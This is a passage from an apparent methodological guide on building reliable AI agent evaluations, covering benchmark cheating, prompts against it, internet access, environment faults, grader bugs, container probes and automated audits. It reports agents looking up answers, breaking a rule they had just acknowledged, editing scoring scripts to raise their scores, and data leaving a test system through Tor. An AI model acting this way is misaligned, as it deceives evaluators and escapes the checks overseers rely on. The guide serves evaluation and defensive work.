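Different definitions account for some of the rest. CAISI counted a run only if the agent solved the task by cheating, and it notes that unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. Dreadnode labels a pass as cheated if the transcript contains any sign of cheating, whether or not it helped. Searching for the competition's name with details of the puzzle therefore counts as cheating even if the search returns nothing, but looking up a general technique does not.

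The setups also differed. CAISI's logs came from older models and covered 40 Cybench tasks instead of 23. Dreadnode's agents had a search tool, which probably made looking for a walkthrough a more obvious step. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest another reason, that other evaluations may already suppress cheating by instructing agents not to do it. That doesn't fit CAISI's Cybench runs, because CAISI says it had not told the models they couldn't look up walkthroughs. Nobody has run both audits on the same transcripts, so we don't know how much each difference contributes.

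AISI's figures lie between the two. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the scope of the task or breaks a stated rule, and it includes failed attempts. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs by that measure, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In Dreadnode's study, the same model attempted to cheat on 56.5% of tasks at baseline, 30.4% with the standard prompt and 8.7% with the severe one. The two prompted rates are the fairer comparison because AISI's tasks come with rules, and 14.1% falls between them. This is only a rough check, though, because the tasks were different.

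Dreadnode's 26.1% also doesn't measure how agents would have scored with the leaks closed, because many of the agents that cheated could have solved the task anyway. GPT-5.4 passed 10 tasks at baseline, only 2 of them cleanly, and Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold. Yet with the standard prompt it passed 9 tasks cleanly, and Claude Opus 4.8's clean passes rose from 8 at baseline to 20.

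The clean pass rate of agents told not to cheat is a better estimate of what they can do without cheating. It was 36.0% with the standard prompt and 34.4% with the severe one. By this measure, the same models' baseline pass rate is inflated by about six or seven percentage points, rather than the 15 that the headline figures suggest. Even this figure is rough, because some agents still cheated and each model tried each task only once per condition. By the researchers' estimate, two runs of one model over the 23 tasks can differ by about four passes through chance alone.

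Results for individual tasks show both situations. On three tasks, agents passed 20 times at baseline and only four times under the severe prompt, always with signs of cheating, so the baseline passes almost certainly depended on the leaks. On two other tasks, agents also passed 20 times at baseline, always with signs of cheating, but nine of their 11 passes under the severe prompt showed no such signs. This suggests that at least some agents had looked up answers they could have worked out.

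### Telling agents not to cheat

An instruction not to cheat is easy to add, and it worked fairly well in Dreadnode's study, reducing attempts to cheat from 33.0% of runs to 8.5% and passes with signs of cheating from 78 to 11. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite an experiment with impossible coding tasks in which stricter instructions reduced cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%. Poolside added a sentence to its SWE-Bench Pro prompts that forbade copying solutions from the web or the project's history. In early testing, this reduced but did not stop cheating by a model especially prone to it.

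The prompts' effect varied widely between models. Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat on 65.2% of tasks at baseline, the highest rate of any model, and on none under the severe prompt. Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17.4% in all three conditions. The blog version of the Dreadnode study says that the prompts made four models cheat more, but the full paper finds that such increases could be due to chance, which is the safer interpretation.

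The agents that still cheated under the severe prompt also did so differently. Web look-ups fell from 161 runs to 25, while searches of the agent's own container rose slightly, from 15 to 20. Seven models that had never searched the container at baseline did so under the severe prompt. An increase of five runs in 506 is too small to show that the prompt made agents switch methods, and most of the shift comes from the drop in web look-ups. The severe prompt may also have given some agents the idea of searching the container, because it lists the kinds of file they must not read.

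Long failure seems to make agents less likely to follow the instruction, at least in some runs. Under the severe prompt, Qwen 3.6 Plus spent about 145 messages on a cryptography puzzle before it found a walkthrough and wrote that it should not read the page. About 80 messages later, still without a solution, it opened a walkthrough and used the answer. Kouremetis and colleagues found seven such cases under the severe prompt, in which the agent mentioned the rule and then broke it.

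A clear rule is useful even when agents break it, because the evaluator can then fairly treat the run as a violation. But the rule has to forbid cheating without forbidding legitimate work. CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, barred agents from looking up further details of the flaw. Taken literally, that ruled out downloading the program's source code, which a human researcher would normally do. The new rule allows the source code but forbids detailed analyses of the flaw and ready-made attacks. With the rewritten prompts, CAISI's transcript review also raised fewer false alarms.

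Rules like these can undo the blinding described earlier. An agent that reads "This evaluation is monitored for integrity" has been told that it is in a test. This may not matter much in a capability test, since the evaluator wants the agent to try its best and stay within the rules. But it could change the behaviour that a behavioural test is meant to study. In that kind of test, a rule that a real client might set is less likely to reveal the test, and blocking access to the answers is less likely still to do so.

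### Cutting off the internet

Disconnecting the agent from the internet removes walkthroughs, newer versions and hosted copies at once, but also resources that a working programmer or hacker would use. In CAISI's evaluations, agents used the internet most often to install software packages. On hacking tasks, they also read documentation and used FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers that helps with some cryptography puzzles. Some tasks can't run offline. Poolside mentions one in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, that requires downloading a YouTube video. In one run of that task, GPT-5.4 also searched a website about speedruns (attempts to finish a game as fast as possible) for the solution.

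Even a person reading the transcript can't always tell whether a search was legitimate. In another Terminal-Bench task, an agent looked for problems similar to its own and found a small graphics program that had inspired the task but was not its solution. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, because recognising that someone has solved a similar problem is an important engineering skill. Blocking web access would have prevented the agent from showing that skill.

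CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, but for hacking evaluations it allows package installation and access to a short list of approved sites. The difference makes sense because the package installer can download the repaired program in a coding task, while in a hacking task it mostly provides ordinary tools. For offline evaluations, the evaluator has to put every package the agent might need into the container beforehand, or some agents will fail because software is missing.

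In at least some of its evaluations, AISI has instead given agents open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it and AISI wanted to find out what the models could really do. This access carries risks beyond a wrong score. In one such evaluation, the institute's security monitoring found data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI says the internet access was central to the incident.

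However, open internet access can also make an evaluation less realistic. CAISI points out that a programmer fixing a real bug cannot look ahead to see how somebody else fixed it. Tasks taken from old competitions or bug reports have published answers, unlike most real work. An agent given such a task and open internet access therefore has more help than it would in practice, while an agent with no internet access has less. Limiting the agent to an approved list of sites comes closer to real conditions than either, provided the evaluator checks what each site contains.

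New tasks would avoid most of the conflict, because an agent could use the whole internet without finding the answers there. Kouremetis and colleagues cite CTFusion, which builds a benchmark from hacking competitions and argues that only live, unreleased challenges offer a lasting solution. But once someone publishes a solution to a task, an agent may find it online, so the evaluator has to keep writing or finding new tasks, and scores from different sets of tasks are hard to compare. If the evaluator has to use an old benchmark, the best level of internet access depends on the claim the results are meant to support. If the claim is about what the agent can work out for itself, the agent should run offline. If the claim is about what an attacker could do with the model, the agent needs some internet access, and someone has to read the transcripts to see how the agent used it.

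## Making the environment work as the agent is told it does

An agent that fails because its offline container is missing a package gets the same zero as one that lacks the skill. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) lists other such obstacles, including rate limits, fragile screen elements and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out bots). A reader can often tell these failures from a lack of skill by checking the transcript, but not from the score alone.

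| Fault | Typical sign in the transcript | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or package | "Command not found" or an import error, then attempts to install or rebuild the missing piece | Install it beforehand, or tell the agent that it is absent |
| Conflicting instructions | The agent weighs two rules against each other, or obeys one and loses marks under the other | Read the whole assembled prompt and remove one of the rules |
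| Time or token limit | The record stops in the middle of useful work, with no final answer | Raise the limit, or present the result as a score at that limit |
| Refusal | The agent declines to help, or stops trying without giving a reason | Count refusals separately from failed attempts |
| Provider error | Empty replies, replies cut off mid-sentence, garbled tool calls | Retry the failed call, or change provider and rerun |
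| Overly strict grader | The final answer looks right to a reader, but the grader rejects it | Correct the grader and regrade the saved answers |

A grading fault usually takes the least work to fix, because the agent's work is still valid and the evaluator only has to correct the grading. The other faults affect what the agent did, so the evaluator has to run the task again.

### Missing tools and missing information

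Kirgis and colleagues report that in many agent evaluations, errors in using tools account for more than half of failed tasks. This figure includes both errors by agents misusing working tools and errors caused by broken tools, so it is a poor guide to how many failures fixing the tools would prevent. A more informative experiment by the research lab Transluce found that installing Python packages missing from the default scaffold of a cybersecurity benchmark alone raised performance by 10%.

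A missing tool isn't always a fault. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times human experts on most of its tasks and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. The lack of a convenient tool is part of a task's difficulty if a skilled person can do the task with what the agent has, but a task that no one can do under those conditions can't distinguish good agents from bad ones.

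Missing information can matter as much as missing software. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave coding agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. Each task had a published specialist model that the agent could find and run. The researchers varied how much they told the agent, from the task description alone, to the name of the right specialist model and instructions for loading it, to a complete recipe. They also varied the time limit, the size of the agent's own model and two other settings, which made 432 combinations and more than 18,000 runs.

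What the agent knew had the largest effect, ahead of the time limit and the size of the model. An undocumented tool could therefore make a strong model look like a weak one. But an evaluator who supplies the complete recipe is no longer testing whether the agent can work out the method. Wiedmann and colleagues also found that about 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration, so one pass after adding a missing instruction is very little evidence that its absence was the problem.

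Some evaluators fix problems in the environment during the run. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, and they allowed a person to step in when the agent met obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, because it forgot where certain credentials were stored. It is debatable whether that was an obstacle in the environment or a weakness of the agent, since remembering where things are stored seems like part of the task. Kapoor and colleagues recommend documenting every intervention, which at least lets readers judge for themselves.

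Sometimes the environment can't run a task. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of "infrastructure challenges". The other 23 make up 4.6% of the set. If a model solved 70% of the 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it would have done on the other 23.

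### Instructions that conflict

The text that reaches an agent often comes from several people or teams. The benchmark's designers write the task, the scaffold's developers add general advice, and the model's provider may add a system prompt. Kirgis and colleagues describe an evaluation in which the benchmark's prompt told the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible. Each instruction was sensible by itself, but the conflict between them reduced accuracy. An evaluator who reads only the benchmark's files won't see such a conflict, but could find it by inspecting requests on their way to the model with a proxy like the one Souly and colleagues used. When instructions conflict, the evaluator should usually keep the one that the grader enforces.

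Instructions can also be wrong or unclear in themselves, as in many of the faulty τ-bench tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) announced a revision of its 170-task suite, from which it had been publishing results since March 2025. It removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, nearly a third of the suite in total. METR says the changes were generally for tasks that had a confusing description, were easy to reward-hack or had errors in the scoring function, but it doesn't give a count for each reason. Since reward hacking raises scores and confusion lowers them, the number of changes alone doesn't show which way the old suite was biased.

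### Time and token limits

The point at which an evaluation cuts off a run can affect the ranking of agents more than the designer intended. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if most failures come from interrupted runs, a small gain in efficiency can produce a large gain in accuracy. With a 20-minute limit, for example, an agent that needs 19 minutes passes and one that needs 21 fails, even if their abilities are nearly the same.

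They also cite a study of cyberattack tasks in which performance was log-linear in the number of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, up to 50 million. In other words,

$$\text{performance} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{tokens}),$$

so each tenfold increase in the budget adds about the same amount, $b$. If this holds, an evaluator can't raise the limit to the point where it stops mattering, at least within the range studied. The limit has to be part of the claim ("solves 40% of these tasks within a million tokens").

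Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes and found that a longer limit improved results only when the agent had enough information, or a capable enough model, to use the extra time. Checking what the agent was doing when time ran out can therefore show whether raising the limit is likely to help. An agent that was still making progress may only need longer, but more time is unlikely to help one that had tried the same broken command 30 times.

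The evaluator must also decide how to score an interrupted run. Wiedmann and colleagues give it no score, while many benchmarks count it as a failure. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts, of which four succeed, two fail and four run out of time. It scores 40% if the interrupted runs count as failures and 67% if they are excluded. The 40% is the better estimate of what a user with the same time limit would get, since the 67% covers only the runs that finished, which were probably the easier ones. METR checks after its runs whether the model had a sufficient token budget, which is one way to find out how much the choice matters.

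### Refusals

Kirgis and colleagues report that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found they had been underestimating models on a cybersecurity evaluation because refusals counted as failures, although a model that refuses to attack a computer may still be able to do it. Some were hard refusals, in which the model abruptly ended the evaluation, and others were soft refusals, in which it stopped engaging with the task. Soft refusals are harder to find because a model that has stopped trying looks much like one that cannot find a solution.

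Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. A refusal is a failure like any other if a company wants to use the model for its own security testing. But if a government wants to know what the model could do for an attacker, a refusal is closer to a missing measurement, since an attacker may find a way around it. Calculating the pass rate only from runs in which the agent really tried partly solves this problem. However, a model may refuse the most dangerous tasks most often, and if these are also the hardest, the remaining runs will make it look more capable than it is.

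### Scaffolds and providers

The research organisation Epoch AI compared the same models' results under different scaffolds. The Decoder reports that on SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 (both models date from 2025). The scores were between roughly 55% and 72%, so these differences are big enough to reorder a leaderboard. A low score under one scaffold understates what the model can do, though the scaffold isn't necessarily at fault. Kirgis and colleagues add that developers increasingly train their models to work with their own scaffolds, so a failure with an open-source scaffold may not occur with the developer's.

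METR's experience suggests that the effect can be much smaller. In January 2026 it moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, and ran five models on the same tasks with both. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect, while o3's was 94 with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. The confidence intervals were so wide that these differences could easily be noise. METR also compared scores task by task, which is a more sensitive test, and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. On the revised task suite, it ran three models with both and found almost no difference. METR also tried the commercial scaffolds Claude Code and Codex and found no difference, according to a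 correction to the critical forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*.

These results may be compatible with Epoch AI's. METR first tries each model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits the model, and adjusts that scaffold to remove what METR calls spurious failures. If most of the difference between scaffolds comes from such failures, little of it will remain after the adjustment. An evaluator who skips this step will probably see differences closer to those Epoch AI found.

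For models with public weights, the evaluator also has to choose which company's servers to use. Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 through 15 providers on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model answered around 80% correctly with the best providers but less than 40% with two others. The causes Epoch AI found across its provider tests included rate limits, empty or truncated replies, lower token limits than advertised, and settings that the provider passed on incorrectly. MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between running its model through its own interface and through standard ones, though it has an interest in recommending its own. Epoch AI also found that providers tended to serve newer models worse than established ones, so evaluations done soon after a release are the most likely to be affected.

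GPQA Diamond isn't an agent test, and agents are probably more vulnerable, because each run needs many replies. If a provider spoils a fraction $p$ of replies independently, the chance that a run of $n$ replies contains at least one bad one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If one reply in a thousand is bad, a run of 1,000 replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one bad reply. A good scaffold will detect an empty reply and resend the request, so most of these runs need not fail. But a truncated reply can look complete, and the agent may then continue from an incomplete plan. Evaluators should allow retries only for technical errors they have defined beforehand, since otherwise retries give the agent extra attempts at the task.

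### Tests that reject correct work

A scoring bug in HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the computed results of scientific papers, the grader accepted numbers only within intervals that were too narrow, which understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. Kirgis and colleagues take both figures from posts that METR and Kapoor published on X in 2025, and don't state whether the figures are relative or in percentage points. If the true score were 60%, a relative underestimate of 16% would produce a reported score of about 50%, while an underestimate of 16 percentage points would produce 44%. The two figures therefore shouldn't be compared with each other or applied to other models.

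Other corrections have gone the opposite way. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a mistake in the statistical model that converts task results into time horizons. Fixing it reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% but did not affect the agents' runs.

An overly strict grader lowers scores more as models improve. Suppose it rejects all correct work on a fraction $f$ of the tasks, and an agent can solve a fraction $a$ of all the tasks. If the faulty tasks are no harder or easier than the others, the measured score is $a(1-f)$, and the loss is $af$. With $f = 16\%$, an agent that can solve 30% of the tasks loses about 5 percentage points, and one that can solve 90% loses about 14. No agent can score above 84%, so progress on the benchmark may seem to have stopped when most of the remaining failures are grading errors.

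In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Such tests make models fail, so they were bound to be overrepresented in this sample, and the percentage can't be applied to the whole benchmark.

The audit does set a minimum for the whole benchmark. About 82 flawed problems out of 500 is 16.4%, even if every other test is perfect. The true share of tests that reject correct work is probably closer to this minimum than to 59.4%, because models pass the remaining problems more often, which they could hardly do if the tests usually rejected good solutions. (There is an exception. A model that remembers the original fix from its training data can satisfy a test that demands some detail the task never mentions, and OpenAI also found that frontier models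 had seen some of the problems in training.)

OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro judged about 30% of the 731 public tasks to be broken. This percentage is of the whole public set, so it can serve as an estimate for that set. It is well above the 16.4% minimum for the older SWE-bench Verified, so it doesn't show that SWE-bench Pro is in better condition.

A correct test may become incorrect over time. Kirgis and colleagues cite Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, where over half of the tasks changed in some way in a single year. An agent that reports the current correct answer may fail because the answer key is out of date.

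Evaluators tend to look for grading errors among failures, particularly when a strong model fails an easy task. If they fix only those errors, scores can only go up. But tests can also be too lenient. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which project maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests, often for poor code quality or for not following the project's standards. An audit should also include a random sample of passes.

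### When the description of the environment is false

A false description of the environment may make a run unusable even if the agent can still work and the grader is correct. This happened in the four Claude incidents that Anthropic examined, where the instructions wrongly ruled out internet access.

An agent that believes it can reach only the test environment, because the evaluator told it so, may reasonably conclude that the evaluators set up any server that responds, and that breaking into it is part of the exercise. The same applies if the evaluator tells the agent that a real company is fictional. The resulting run is evidence of what the agent does to targets it believes are fake, but it doesn't show whether the agent would knowingly attack a real company or would have stopped if it had known the truth.

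False beliefs aren't always a confound, because many behavioural tests depend on them. The setup can combine what the evaluator tells the agent with what is true in four ways:

| | The target is simulated | The target is real |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent believes it is simulated** | An open exercise | A false belief that makes real harm look harmless |
| **The agent believes it is real** | A false belief that makes a harmless act look harmful | Ordinary use |

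Blinding is meant to put the run in the lower left cell. The evaluator wants to know how the agent behaves in ordinary use, and the agent believes what it would believe there, so the run is relevant even though the belief is false. In the upper right cell, the agent believes it is doing an exercise, but its actions have real consequences. The measurement depends on whether the agent's belief matches the one in the evaluator's claim.

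It is also hard to know what the agent believed. An agent told it is offline may notice that a download succeeds or that a web address leads to a public site. Some agents will mention the contradiction and stop, and others will explain it away. How an agent handles evidence against its instructions is worth studying, but a run with an accidental contradiction is a poor way to study it because the evaluator hasn't controlled how strong the evidence was or when the agent saw it.

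An evaluator, like the agent, can mistakenly treat the prompt as proof that the environment was closed. The container's settings, the firewall and any proxy determine whether a connection goes through, regardless of the prompt. Someone may have copied a line such as "You have no internet access" from an older version of the task. An agent that writes "I have no internet access" in its reasoning is probably repeating the prompt, so this adds no evidence. A transcript without outside connections adds none either, because an agent that believes it is offline may never try to connect.

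To keep the description accurate, the evaluator can have the harness write it from the same configuration file that sets up the network. The evaluator should separately state what the agent may do. "You have no internet access" is a description, and if it is false, the agent has no rule about using the internet. "Do not contact any machine outside this list" is a rule that remains clear even if the network is misconfigured.

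## Testing the setup before the real runs

An evaluator can find many faults in a setup before running the model under test. A script that does nothing will reveal a grader that passes empty work, and another short script can check whether a container is really offline. A sensible order is:

1. Put an agent that does nothing, an agent that acts at random and a known correct solution through the harness and grader.
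2. Test from inside the container what the agent can reach.
3. Move the grader and the answers out of its reach.
4. Confirm that every run starts from the same state.
5. Do a few runs with a real agent and read all of them.
6. Record the versions and settings, the claim, and the rules for exclusions and reruns.

A repair at any step can break something that worked before, so after each repair the evaluator should repeat the earlier steps, most of which take minutes.

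### Dummy agents and a known solution

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o. The empty agent passes 6% of the retail tasks.

The airline figure is so high because 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the rules and decline. The grader compares the database at the end of the run with the correct one. Since the correct outcome is no change, an agent that never reads the request and changes nothing also passes. Including such tasks is reasonable because declining is part of the job, but the comparison doesn't show whether the agent knew why it should decline.

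It doesn't follow that the GPT-4o agent was worse than useless. Suppose an agent leaves the database alone on a share $r$ of the impossible tasks and solves a share $c$ of the others. Its score is

$$0.38\,r + 0.62\,c.$$

An agent could score 35% by solving none of the possible tasks and declining 92% of the impossible ones, or by solving 56% of the possible tasks and wrongly changing something in every impossible one. Reporting separate scores for possible and impossible tasks would show which it did.

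A better fix is to make the agent give its reason. In *Navital Gym* (2026), a set of office tasks from India, the customer-support agent has to submit a decision and a reason code, which the grader checks, so the agent can't pass by declining without reading the order. *Navital Gym* also requires that scripted agents that read nothing solve no more than 25% of tasks. On 50 payment tasks, an empty agent and one that always refuses solve none, and one that always gives the most common answer solves two. But a grader that fails agents like these can still accept bad work. On the public set of tax tasks, a script that reads everything but makes two careless mistakes scores 80%.

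An agent that acts at random can reveal goals that are easy to reach by accident but that an agent that does nothing would never reach. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of interactive puzzle environments, uses random play of up to a million steps to check that no level beyond the tutorials can be solved by luck. Random play also exposes crashes and malformed output. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), a random agent reached the goal in nine of 43 planning environments in every one of about 50 attempts. Reaching the goal in those nine is not evidence of planning, though reaching it in very few steps might be. The random agent needs several attempts at each task, since one success may be a fluke. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, used ten attempts per task. After an earlier round of random runs, its developers tightened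 two measures, dropped a third and replaced a fourth.

Running a known correct solution tests for the opposite fault, a task that nobody can pass. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance work, replayed the correct actions through the same harness and grader that the models would use, and got full marks in all five repeats. If the correct solution always fails, the environment is probably broken or the grader is too strict. If it passes only sometimes, something in the setup varies between runs.

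But a grader that accepts only the reference solution would also pass this test. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) therefore adds a correct answer in an acceptable alternative spelling, which the grader must accept. It also adds a run that states the right outputs without taking the required actions, which the grader must reject.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Reporting how a do-nothing agent scores is one item on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Zhu and colleagues compiled it from their own experience, from known faults, and from 17 benchmarks, most of them in use at leading AI developers between January 2024 and March 2025. It has three parts:

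- Task validity means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability that the task is supposed to test. The evaluator checks, among other things, that tool versions are fixed, that nothing remains from earlier runs, that the agent cannot reach the answers, and that an automatic solver can complete the task.
- Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent succeeded. The checks depend on the grading method. A grader that searches for a phrase has to cope with "not" in front of it and with an agent that lists every possible answer. For a model acting as judge, there should be evidence that it is accurate and consistent.
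- Reporting covers the faults that remain. The developers should describe them, estimate their effect, and give confidence intervals and the scores of trivial agents.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Some flaws raised scores and others lowered them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its tests varied the numbers in the input but not the input's shape. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points. These findings describe the benchmarks as of 2025, and their developers may have fixed them since.

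UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* is more useful as a list of things to test than as a score, because each item counts for one point however much damage a failure could do. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, satisfied eight of the ten items on task validity, but one of the two it failed was keeping the agent isolated from the answers. The agent could write to the place where the tests were stored, and that fault alone would let an agent score 100% without doing any of the tasks. The checklist fits all its questions on one page, so an evaluator can go through them before each new evaluation.

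### Probing the container

The configuration shows only what the evaluator intended, so the evaluator can check what the agent will actually find by running a short program, called a probe, inside the container. The probe runs under the same user account and through the same tool that the agent will use. In the four Claude incidents described earlier, where the instructions wrongly said there was no internet access, trying one connection from inside the container would probably have exposed the mistake.

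| What the probe tries | Expected result | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to a machine that the evaluator owns and has left off the approved list | The connection fails | The network is more open than the evaluator thinks |
| Connect to each approved site and install a package | Both succeed | Agents will fail for lack of software or information |
| Look for passwords and access keys in settings and files | It finds only those the task needs | The agent could act on outside systems under someone's account |
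| Search for a harmless marker stored next to the answers | It finds nothing | The agent can reach the answers |
| Write to the folders that hold tests, scoring code and results | The system refuses | The agent could change its own score |
| Report its user account and any access to the host machine's controls | An ordinary account with no such access | A fault inside the container could spread to the host |

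Most of these expectations match the Agent-Eval Checklist, a separate list of 30 yes-or-no questions in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026). They advise setting permissions for each task instead of applying one permissive default to a whole benchmark. The probe should then run in every task's container, because a result from one container is weak evidence about the others.

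A clean result covers only the actions the probe tried, and an agent may try others. The evaluator should delete the probe and its logs before the real runs, since a leftover file called "network_probe" would be a cue.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

Some agents will edit the scoring code if it is in a folder they can edit. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks, such as predicting credit risk, and asked them to improve a test score. The prompt did not mention tampering. In half of these runs, the agent changed, or proposed changing, the evaluation script or the way it reported the score.

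Atinafu and Cohen then locked the evaluator by computing the score with a clean copy of the code kept outside the agent's workspace. Successful tampering fell from 50% of runs to zero. They write in their abstract that locking eliminated the attempts, but their results show only that the attempts no longer succeeded. An agent could still edit the copy in its workspace, though this no longer affected the score. Median run time rose by 25–31%. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, full protection added only about 2%, so much of the increase probably comes from the extra scoring that active agents trigger.

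The figure of one half needs some care because it comes from two open models, TinyLlama and a larger Qwen model, and counts any edit to the evaluation script, even an innocent one. It also pools two agent designs in equal numbers, so it would be one half if one design always edited the script and the other never did. The result for locking is more likely to carry over to other agents, since it depends on where the scoring code is and very little on the agent.

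Atinafu and Cohen used a scripted attacker in place of a model. When they locked only the evaluator, the attacker could still read the held-out test data in every run. It could still tamper with the evaluator when they only blocked access to the data. Using both protections together prevented the tampering and the data access.

Coding benchmarks have a further difficulty because the grader has to run the agent's code to test it. SWE-bench restores its own test files first, but Wang and colleagues point out that other files the agent added remain, and that some of these can affect the test report the grader relies on. It is safer to copy the agent's work into a fresh container, run it there, and have a program outside that container determine whether it passed.

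### Resetting state between runs

A run can leave behind files, database entries or stored results that help or hinder the next one. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks, checks that its environments reset correctly by building each one twice from a clean state and comparing the files, calendars, reminders, notes and email. An evaluator can extend this check by letting an agent change the environment between the two builds.

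The grader can also alter the database it is grading, as Chen discovered on τ-bench. The benchmark's scoring function resets the database and runs the reference solution to work out the correct final state, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. Chen's harness called the function again after each session had ended. The second call compared the reference solution with itself, so nearly every session passed.

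Chen repaired the fault and rescored 4,320 runs by replaying the recorded tool calls. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each of the four agents lost 24 to 34 percentage points, and the highest-scoring agent dropped to third, although its original lead over the second could have been due to chance. The benchmark's own software uses only the first result, which is correct, so the fault is no reason to doubt published τ-bench scores. It came from combining two pieces of software that each worked as their developers expected.

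Testing with a do-nothing agent would have exposed the fault. When Chen ran the faulty version with an agent that only said goodbye and changed nothing, the database check passed. The evaluator can also score one finished run twice, or rescore several runs in a different order. If any verdict changes, the grader is altering something it should only read.

### Automated audits

Going through 30 questions by hand for every benchmark takes time, so Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built BenchJack to do it. BenchJack directs a coding agent (Claude Code in their experiments) to map how a benchmark computes its scores, look for missing boundaries, and write a program that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. They applied it to ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack reported 219 flaws and achieved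 near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks.

The number of flaws doesn't reliably indicate how serious they are. Many flaws affect only one task, but a single missing boundary between agent and grader can make a whole benchmark exploitable. The most common causes of the near-perfect scores were that the agent and grader shared an environment and that the grader relied on output the agent could have altered.

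Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The original attacks then almost always failed, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. The repairs more than halved the share of exploitable tasks on only four benchmarks, all of which already kept the agent and grader well apart. Further rounds brought all four below 10%. WebArena and OSWorld reached zero, meaning BenchJack found no further attacks, though another auditor might. Repairs to the code did little where the agent and grader ran in the same process, and Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need a new design.

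The near-perfect scores show what the setup would allow, but none of this shows that published scores on these benchmarks are false. BenchJack could read the benchmark's code and had instructions to score without doing the work, whereas an ordinary agent has instructions to do the task and may never see the scoring code. Wang and colleagues did not rescore any model's published results. To learn whether a particular score is inflated, someone has to look at the runs behind it.

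Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, did this for 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. They call a benchmark's protocol valid if an agent needs the intended ability to earn the score. For each transcript, a judge model asks whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. Where a fair comparison exists, they measure the inflation as

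$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

the score obtained with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it.

The largest gap, 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, came from an empty submission to WildClawBench that received full marks. An evaluator who had run a do-nothing agent on that task would have seen the fault. The other four cases with a comparison had gaps between 0.45 and 0.86. These are individual cases, so their average wouldn't be an estimate for any benchmark.

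The share of transcripts with a confirmed problem ranged from zero on several benchmarks to 67% on Frontier Science, where the agents mostly found the source paper and copied from it. The Frontier Science figure covers only passing runs, and for five of the benchmarks Shao and colleagues had selected transcripts that already looked suspicious. On 53 hand-labelled transcripts, the judge was right in 29 of the 31 cases it flagged but missed nine of the 38 real problems.

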